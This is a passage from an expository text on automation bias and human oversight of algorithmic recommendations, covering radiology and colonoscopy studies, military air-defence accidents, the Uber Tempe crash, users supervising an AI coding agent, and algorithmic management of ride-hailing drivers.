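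The Berlin students showed little sign of such blanket distrust. Their suspicion was limited to the function that had failed, and an early wrong diagnosis did not measurably slow them in dealing with later ones. But Reichenbach and colleagues report how thoroughly the students checked correct diagnoses, not how often they rejected them. If operators can't easily check a recommendation, rejecting it may be their only way to act on their suspicion.

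Trainers can reduce this risk by including plenty of cases where the tool is right, and by correcting trainees who reject good advice as well as those who accept bad advice. Trainers should also tell trainees how often the tool fails in real work. Otherwise, a course in which one recommendation in five is wrong may lead them to think the real tool is just as unreliable.

### Starting with a perfect system

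Training often introduces a tool through examples that all go well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a rating that the researchers said was from an AI. The first ten ratings, in a training set, were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

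| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that rated an image as more worrying than it was.

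All three groups also gave wrong ratings to nearly a fifth of the images the AI rated correctly, so the radiologists weren't simply copying it. On these averages, the inexperienced group would have rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly, compared with 70% if they had accepted every suggestion.

Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much that good start contributed. There was also no group that read the images without suggestions. In the Berlin study, students who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to follow its wrong diagnosis, whether it had been right 5 or 20 times before. If radiologists respond the same way, adding one wrong suggestion to the training set would help more than shortening the set.

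The Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, lists other possible safeguards, including showing users how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment tested none of these.

Experience may protect radiologists better against some errors than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans from the same 20 cases with and without AI. In cases where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. With only 30 readings per group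 in each condition, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the AI's false findings.

Radiologists can also miss cancers that the AI fails to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. As in the spacecraft cabin, radiologists would need to practise on unmarked cancers as well as false findings.

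These experiments include far more AI errors than a good screening tool would make, so they don't measure the tool's overall effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women in which radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses that need testing. Drills should aim to reduce the harm from the AI's errors without missing the extra cancers it helps radiologists find.

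### Learning that the advice was wrong

The Berlin students could find out when the aid had failed, because the researchers told them or the alarm stayed red. Many operators never get this feedback, including bail judges when they detain a defendant.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and answered those again. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer each time. In one experiment, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. The researchers told half of the students the correct answer after each conversation.

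In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against a correct answer in which the student had been highly confident. The share of students who gave up their correct answer was:

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to resist an assistant that kept misleading them. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, and the ten-point gap in the bottom row could be due to chance. Across the experiments, students tended to rely on the assistant from the start and to rely on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Trainers who plant errors in practice cases therefore also have to reveal them, preferably while trainees still remember why they decided as they did.

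Feedback protected people less when they knew little about the question. In the last conversation of an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, each student discussed a question they had felt unsure about. Even after feedback on four wrong answers, 61% accepted the assistant's fifth wrong answer. Practice cases should therefore include some that trainees find hard, because operators may need the most help with them.

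Students who had no feedback rated the misleading assistant as incorrect more often than the helpful one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet they adopted its answer about as often in the last conversation (89% compared with 90%). Asking trainees at the end of a course whether they now recognise the tool's mistakes could therefore overstate what they have learned.

An assistant that is always wrong is also easier to recognise as unreliable than one that is occasionally wrong. Most operators use assistants that are occasionally wrong, and may need far more than four examples to learn when to doubt them.

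Being told the right answer may not teach people how sure to be of their own judgement. Someone is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 90% of the judgements they make with 90% confidence are right. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people can learn this from an AI. 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. For the first 100 images, they learned the right answer after each judgement. They were right about 70% of the time, but were at least 90% certain in almost half of their judgements.

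The participants then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally judged new images without it. During practice, one group saw only the AI's verdicts. Another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, so they were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw more cautious probabilities, which made the AI look less certain than its accuracy justified.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041 (zero is perfect). All three groups became about three or four percentage points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. Seeing the cautious probabilities seems mainly to have taught people to be less certain in general, without making them much better at identifying cancerous cells.

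Overconfidence is one reason operators reject good advice, so it might help if a practice version of a tool showed less certainty than the working version. But the experiment tested people without the AI, so it can't show whether they would have made better decisions about when to override it. Trainees would also have to learn that the working version shows certainty differently.

### Patriot and AEGIS

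The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar. Both can be set to pick out threats for a person to engage, or to fire automatically unless a person stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the Army and Navy used similar automation in different ways.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for Patriot, partly because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in using their judgement. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' trust in it. The Navy gave people a larger role in AEGIS. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft the system tracks, and they can do so manually even when it is in an autonomous mode.

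During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot classified the first, a British Tornado, as a radar-homing missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, cites evidence that earlier tests had shown that Patriot could confuse aircraft with such missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault, and the training had not covered it.

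The second aircraft hit was a US Navy F-18. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* how a new precaution contributed. After the first accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before Patriot fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer directing the units ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor hit the F-18.

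Hawley argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. After the Gulf War, the Army had reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Hawley had warned in 1992 about the dangers of the automatic mode.

Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because Patriot gave them so little time and information to question its classifications. This objection is stronger for the Tornado than for the F-18. In the F-18 case, the officer set off the launch by giving an order without knowing or remembering what it would do in automatic mode. A crew could have discovered that by rehearsing the new standby procedure.

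The Army later added incidents like these to its training and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. The Army laboratory team that studied the accidents had also wanted crews to move beyond rote drills and develop real expertise, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that researchers built for less experienced crews. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened crews' training, and he doubted whether any training could make people reliable supervisors of such a system.

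The Navy's greater reliance on people did not prevent a far deadlier accident. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. AEGIS correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for a military jet. They were also fighting Iranian boats, and decided to fire within about four minutes of the aircraft appearing on radar. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress.

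Ding puts more of the blame on the design of AEGIS. Its display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare altitudes from different moments. AEGIS may also have changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy plane coming in to land. Crew members who looked up the old number would then have seen an aircraft that really was descending. Training might have taught them to watch for reused numbers, but an alert on the screen would have been more dependable.

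The comparison can't prove that either service's approach caused its accidents. The accidents were few and happened in different conditions, and one of the manuals that Kahn and colleagues use to describe the Navy's approach dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. That manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but also told them that if time was short and they could not get the correct reply, they had to assume the aircraft was an enemy. A sailor who followed this advice could know about the fault and still fire on a friendly plane, so practice has to include a safe response to the failure.

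The Navy's tests of AEGIS were also poor preparation for an unexpected aircraft. Ding describes tests in which threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left the range shortly before each test began. Crews could work out roughly when a threat would appear, where it would come from and what type it would be. The crew of the *Vincennes* had to decide whether there was a threat.

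## Keeping skill and attention after training

Operators who finish training well prepared can still get worse at overriding recommendations. They may stop making the effort to check them, lose the ability to decide without the tool, or never find out which of their past overrides were right.

### Why a better algorithm can lead to more mistakes

Checking a recommendation helps only when the recommendation is wrong, so operators have less reason to check a tool as it improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a model in which a person makes more mistakes with a better algorithm than with a worse one.

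In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. An algorithm gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to score higher. The number a measures how informative the scores are. At a = 1 they are random, and as a grows they come closer to separating good candidates from bad ones perfectly. If p is the share of candidates who are good, then

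P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can accept the score or study the application, which takes effort C and always reveals the truth. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, so studying the application is worthwhile only when the chance that the algorithm is wrong is at least C.

Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. The model then gives these results:

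| Algorithm alone is right | Cases the recruiter doesn't check | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |

When the algorithm improves from 75% to 87.5%, the share of unchecked decisions that are wrong falls from 5% to 2.6%. But the recruiter now leaves three times as many decisions unchecked, so total errors rise. They fall again once the algorithm makes very few mistakes.

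The recruiter in this example is behaving sensibly, because saving effort matters more to them than avoiding the extra mistakes. The employer, who loses the most from a bad hire, may prefer more checking.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that people who check always get the right answer. Dell'Acqua derives from this that distrusting the algorithm can never do harm. In real work it often does, as when car-parts merchants overrode good recommendations about old products. If people often get the wrong answer after checking, less checking may improve the results.

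### The recruiters and the résumés

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew which. All of them got feedback on the first 12 résumés, and those with an algorithm used it from the fifth onwards. Only the last 32 résumés, which came without feedback, counted towards the results. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. After Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, the results were roughly as follows, adjusted for differences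 between recruiters:

| Algorithm | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each résumé when they had the weaker of the two imperfect algorithms. They also made more correct decisions, but the difference was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua's claim that they were more accurate depends on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a ten-point scale. They scored about 7.4 on that measure, compared with 7.2 for recruiters with the better algorithm, a borderline statistically significant difference.

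Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% algorithm would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations. Based on the averages in the table, only about 30% of the recommendations they overrode were wrong. For recruiters with the 75% algorithm, about half were wrong, so their overrides made almost no difference overall. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said one algorithm performed "very well" and the other "well", so recruiters may have responded to the wording rather than the percentages.

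The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time checking a tool they believe is better, but only weak evidence that their decisions get worse as a result. It gives employers no reason to install a worse algorithm, since recruiters with the 75% algorithm still scored about ten points below what the 85% algorithm would have achieved alone. An employer would do better to take people off cases where they don't improve on the algorithm's decisions. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives and more engaging tasks as other remedies, but tested neither.

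### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had to watch the road and the system with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, log unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. Uber relied heavily on her. It had designed its software not to brake in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent the crash, even though that would have softened the impact. The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

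The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and left the response to the operator. The operator had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

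Lack of training doesn't explain the operator's failure. She had completed a three-week course that included a written test, a driving test and work on the road with a mentor. Uber's trainees also practised on a closed track with motorised dummies simulating pedestrians, including some crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber banned operators from using phones. She had driven the same route 73 times in self-driving mode since her training, and the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor.

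Uber could have checked whether its operators were following the rules, because each car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat. The crash video showed that this operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. But managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had earned a performance award for late 2017, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

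Uber had removed another safeguard. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, partly so that it could run more cars. The driver had more to do, sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague beside her who might notice her using a phone.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors. It recommended that:

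- Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks and checking that safeguards work
- federal regulators require safety reports from companies testing such cars, and assess whether they monitor their operators adequately
- Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators

A separate review commissioned by Uber recommended unannounced checks on operators. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car and limited each operator to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that the second person and the camera had begun to address the problem, but gave no figures on whether operators were more attentive.

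Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on during later tests. Volvo had simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but automatic braking still has an advantage over more training because it can work when the operator isn't looking.

### Losing the skill to decide alone

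An attentive operator still needs enough skill to recognise a wrong recommendation, or to carry on when the tool is unavailable. People may lose that skill if the tool does most of the work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI that highlights possible growths on the screen increased the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to such a tool performed without it.

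Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them all, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

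A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the AI may not have caused it. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Sánchez notes that seasonal changes, other trends over time or a different mix of patients could also explain it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

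Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of 27.6 years. They may have kept the skill but looked less carefully on days without the AI. If so, reminding them to search thoroughly might help more than retraining them.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across:

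| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, and allowing for differences between patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse than at the start.

The Norwegian study used a different AI system and a different measure from the Polish study, and three of its less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are also compatible with a real fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian doctors stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between working with it and without it, which may have affected how carefully they searched on their own. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether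 AI makes doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy.

If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, some trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefits. This could happen where doctors in the unaided group also use AI on other days.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that people can do worse without AI after using it only briefly. Liu, Christian and colleagues, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People got better results while they had AI, but after losing it they gave up more easily and did worse on their own. Since this happened within a short experiment, it is stronger evidence of reduced willingness to keep trying than of lost professional skill.

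### Practising without the automation

Airline pilots have long relied on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

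Hand-flying skill also seems to depend on practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that how well airline pilots flew a simulator by hand was related to how much manual flying they had done recently. Neither study assigned pilots to different amounts of practice over months or years, so they can't show how much practice is enough. But they suggest that a refresher should include diagnosis and planning as well as handling the controls. A doctor who uses diagnostic software, for example, would work through a whole case unaided, including deciding which tests to order.

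The evidence from colonoscopy and flying doesn't support any particular refresher schedule, such as every three months. An employer could instead have operators do a small random share of their cases without the tool, where this is safe, and arrange practice for those whose results decline. The unaided cases would also provide some practice. But if operators never need to work without the tool and their own judgement adds nothing to it, keeping up the skill may not be worth the effort.

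### Seeing only some of the outcomes

Operators who get feedback on only some of their decisions may not learn when to override the algorithm. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analyse decisions in which people see the outcome only if they act. For example, a doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had cancer, but one who doesn't may never learn whether that was a mistake.

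| | Doctor orders a biopsy | Doctor doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Machine recommends a biopsy | Learns whether the machine was right | Doesn't learn whether overriding it was right |
| Machine advises against | Learns whether overriding it was right | Doesn't learn whether the machine was right |

Suppose a doctor overrides an algorithm's recommendations for 200 patients. For 100 of them, the doctor orders biopsies that the algorithm did not recommend, and finds five cancers. The doctor also decides against recommended biopsies for the other 100, 15 of whom have cancer. The doctor learns about the five cancers the algorithm missed, but not about the 15 that the recommended biopsies would have found.

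De Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision-maker who is unsure whether the machine is better and updates their belief whenever they see an outcome. They prove that in some conditions the decision-maker never makes up their mind, and keeps regularly overriding the machine without ever ignoring it completely. The decision-maker can also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. More experience doesn't necessarily solve either problem, because the decision-maker's own choices determine which evidence they see.

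The result depends on the model's assumption that the missing outcomes never appear. A cancer that a doctor doesn't biopsy may show up a year later in another hospital's records, and an employer can make sure the doctor hears about it. Bail courts can't find out what detained defendants would have done if released. Where the stakes are low enough, an organisation can override its operators at random, as the car-parts retailer did. That experiment gave the retailer information that the merchants could not have got from their ordinary work.

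### Blaming the wrong decision

Even operators who see every outcome may learn the wrong lesson when an outcome follows a long series of decisions. A hospital patient may get worse after a dozen recommendations from several systems, and the operators may not be able to tell which recommendation caused the harm.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with a naval battle game. Each of 26 players had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then got a final score. Each played six games that counted.

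Neither adviser was perfect. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as enemies appeared, but players generally scored higher when they sent them later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less, yet after a bad game players often delayed their attacks and kept the same approach to defence. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players thought they had lost because their defence was too weak, and so held aircraft back from attacking without questioning how they defended.

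The researchers inferred whom players blamed from the changes players made in the next game. No version of the game gave immediate feedback, so the experiment can't show that the delay caused the mistake. Players could follow the score during play, but it didn't show them which decisions had produced it.

A possible remedy is to review a bad outcome step by step with the operators involved. A reviewer could show what each system recommended, what the operator did, and how following or rejecting a particular recommendation might have changed the result. Parakh and Feigh did not test such reviews. Feedback helped the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment, but there it was obvious which advice had been wrong.

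### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as editing files and running programs. The user may have to approve each action, which makes every request for approval a recommendation that the user can reject. Many agents also let users turn on automatic approval. The agent then acts without stopping for approval, and the user has to notice a problem and interrupt.

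*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which published the paper. New users let the agent approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions' experience. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions' experience.

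Anthropic explains the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions by saying that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, because they can reject a bad action before it happens. Automatic approval and interruptions can therefore rise together, although the first could look like growing complacency and the second like growing vigilance. The two trends don't show whether experienced users supervise the agent better.

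The data don't show whether a user interrupted to correct a serious mistake or just changed their mind. They also don't show how many harmful actions users failed to stop. Without this information, we can't calculate override precision or override recall, the measures used for other operators. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching nearly every serious error or almost none.

The figures also don't prove that experience changes people's habits. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, which would leave a more trusting group. Experienced users may also give the agent different work. Automatic approval is reasonable for a task the user can easily undo, but much riskier for one that deletes the only copy of a database.

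The agent can do some of the supervision itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These pauses can direct the user's attention to a difficult choice, but they depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. To find out whether staff catch mistakes the agent makes without pausing, an employer would have to review a sample of completed tasks, including some that nobody interrupted.

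## Workers whose manager is an algorithm

A ride-hailing driver who turns down a passenger may lose a bonus and eventually the right to work on the platform, whereas a programmer who interrupts a coding agent loses only a little time. *Algorithmic management of work on online labor platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between algorithms that match workers with customers and algorithms that control workers. When one system does both, workers may accept its recommendations because they are good or because the penalty for refusing is too high.

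### How Uber and Lyft managed drivers

The term "algorithmic management" comes from Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*. They interviewed 21 drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft in 13 US cities. Nineteen drove part-time, and they had been driving for about five months on average. The researchers also interviewed 12 passengers and analysed 128 posts from drivers' online forums and 132 blog posts and other materials from the companies.

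The companies' software assigned passengers to drivers, usually by distance. A request showed the passenger's name, photo, rating and location, and the driver had 15 seconds to accept it. One driver said the map was so zoomed in that anyone who didn't know the area would struggle to tell whether they wanted to go there. To refuse, a driver had to let the time run out, so the record was the same whether the driver had overridden the request or ignored it.

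Both companies tracked each driver's acceptance rate:

acceptance rate = requests accepted / requests received

Ride-hailing companies sometimes guaranteed hourly pay to drivers whose acceptance rate stayed above a threshold, and drivers with low rates risked a review or removal from the platform. Suppose a company guarantees $200 for a shift to anyone who accepts at least 90% of requests, and a driver would otherwise earn $150 in fares. If 20 requests arrive, the driver can refuse two and keep the guarantee, but a third refusal costs $50, so it's worth accepting a distant passenger who would leave the driver $8 worse off. The vending-machine workers who could make only two overrides per machine faced a similar choice, but they didn't lose pay for overriding.

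The software also displayed a map of areas where high demand had raised fares, which the companies hoped would attract drivers. More than half of the drivers interviewed were not influenced by this "surge" map. Prices sometimes changed by the second, so the higher fare could disappear before a driver arrived. Drivers who did arrive in time might get no requests, or a request from outside the area at the normal price. Suppose the trip to a surge area costs a driver $3 in fuel and time, and offers a 30% chance of an extra $6. The expected extra income is $1.80, which is less than the cost of the trip, so the driver should stay put.

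Some drivers also ignored the map because they thought surge prices were unfair to passengers, drove mainly to meet people, or trusted their own knowledge of the city. Where the higher price applied to the whole city, some drivers did go out to work when notified. Lee and colleagues mention no penalty for ignoring the map, which may help explain why drivers disregarded it much more freely than they refused passengers.

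Passengers rated drivers from one to five stars. Drivers were proud of an average like 4.98 but worried about losing their work if it fell below 4.7. They complained that passengers marked them down for traffic jams, high prices and GPS errors. Drivers could therefore lose standing by following a bad recommendation as well as by refusing one.

A poor rating lowers a driver's average most when the driver has completed few rides. If a driver has an average of 4.8 after 99 rides, a one-star rating reduces it to about 4.76. After only nine rides, it would reduce the average to about 4.4. Drivers who were safely above the danger level told the researchers that they had stopped worrying about small changes. New drivers know least about when to depart from the app's recommendations, and they also risk the most if doing so annoys a passenger.

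### Penalties for justified refusals

Drivers often had good reasons for refusing a request. At night, some women wouldn't pick up men without a profile photo. Drivers also avoided passengers whom others had reported on forums for bad behaviour. Sometimes a glitch displayed a request with only a few seconds left to accept it. These refusals lowered a driver's acceptance rate as much as refusals for no reason. Some drivers emailed the company to explain but often heard nothing back.

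Suppose two drivers each refuse 10 of 100 requests. The first refuses only passengers who would have been dangerous or unprofitable, while the second refuses ordinary passengers to finish watching a film. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but the first driver's override precision is 100% and the second's is 0%.

The companies had a reason to discourage refusals, since a high acceptance rate helps more passengers get a ride quickly. If drivers could refuse without penalty, they could also avoid people because of their race or where they lived. Checking every excuse would be expensive, but a company could check some automatically. For example, it should be able to tell from its own records whether a request reached the driver's phone late. Lee and colleagues did not observe serious problems from the rigid penalties, although with only 21 drivers in the study, they could easily have missed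 some.

Warehouse workers can face a similar penalty. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on how employers use algorithms to control workers, describes a warehouse where handheld scanners recorded events such as lateness and searching a bin that didn't contain the right item. Software turned these records into a score and alerted a manager if the score stayed low. If the stock records sent a worker to the wrong bin, following the instruction could lower the worker's score.

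### Assignments that look like mistakes

Drivers were more willing to accept an inconvenient request if they could see a reason for it. One sometimes drove as far as 17 miles to collect a passenger because so few other drivers were working that he was the closest. Another got a request from more than ten minutes away, although the map showed three drivers close to the passenger. He assumed the GPS had failed and refused the request.

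The second driver may have been wrong about the GPS. Uber told drivers that requests went to the closest driver, but the companies' software also considered factors such as ratings and how long a driver had been logged in. The simplified rule led drivers to mistake some deliberate assignments for errors. They may have been overriding correct recommendations because their training had left out part of the system's goal.

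Lee and colleagues suggest explaining individual assignments, or letting drivers ask about them. They did not test either idea, and the written explanations in Chen and colleagues' tutoring study did not clearly improve people's decisions. A driver would probably benefit most from a fact that bears directly on the choice, such as "the three closer drivers have just accepted other passengers".

The companies also had reasons to keep some details secret. Competitors might copy the method, and drivers might use what they learned to avoid passengers the companies wanted them to pick up.

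### Workarounds

One driver had learned that Lyft searched a wider area for passengers the longer a driver waited. He kept switching the app off and on at traffic lights to keep the search area small and avoid distant requests. Drivers who didn't know this either refused the distant requests, which lowered their acceptance rate, or accepted them and lost money.

Other drivers switched off the app on the way back from a long trip, or stayed in residential areas to avoid collecting drunk passengers from bars. Some wanted a break while still earning guaranteed hourly pay, so they parked between other drivers, where they were unlikely to get a request.

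Workarounds make the acceptance rate misleading. Suppose a driver would get 20 requests and refuse four, for a rate of 80%. By switching off the app at the right moments, the driver avoids those four requests and accepts the other 16, for a rate of 100%. The driver serves the same passengers, but the company's records show perfect agreement with the software.

Kellogg and colleagues found workarounds in many other jobs. Some Airbnb hosts who preferred long stays learned that the platform could penalise them for declining short ones, so they set filters that kept short-stay guests from requesting a booking. Some journalists and legal professionals ignored algorithmic scores, while others changed the information they entered until the software produced the score they wanted. An employer who counts overrides would miss these altered entries, because the final decision matches the recommendation.

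Freelancers need similar knowledge. Sutherland, Jarrahi and colleagues interviewed 20 online freelancers and 19 clients and identified "gig literacies", the skills people develop to cope with a platform's demands. Bellesia (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, adds that freelancers' responses to an algorithmic score depend on how they interpret it. Some see it as a barrier, others as a way to become visible or simply as a rule of the game. Two workers who get the same briefing about a score may therefore react to it differently.

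An employer can't prevent workarounds just by hiding how the system works. When the rules are secret, some workers refuse sensible assignments, and those who discover the rules gain an advantage. If many workers use the same workaround, the employer should find out which recommendation they are trying to avoid. The Lyft driver's workaround suggests that distant requests paid too little for the time they took.

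### What drivers taught each other

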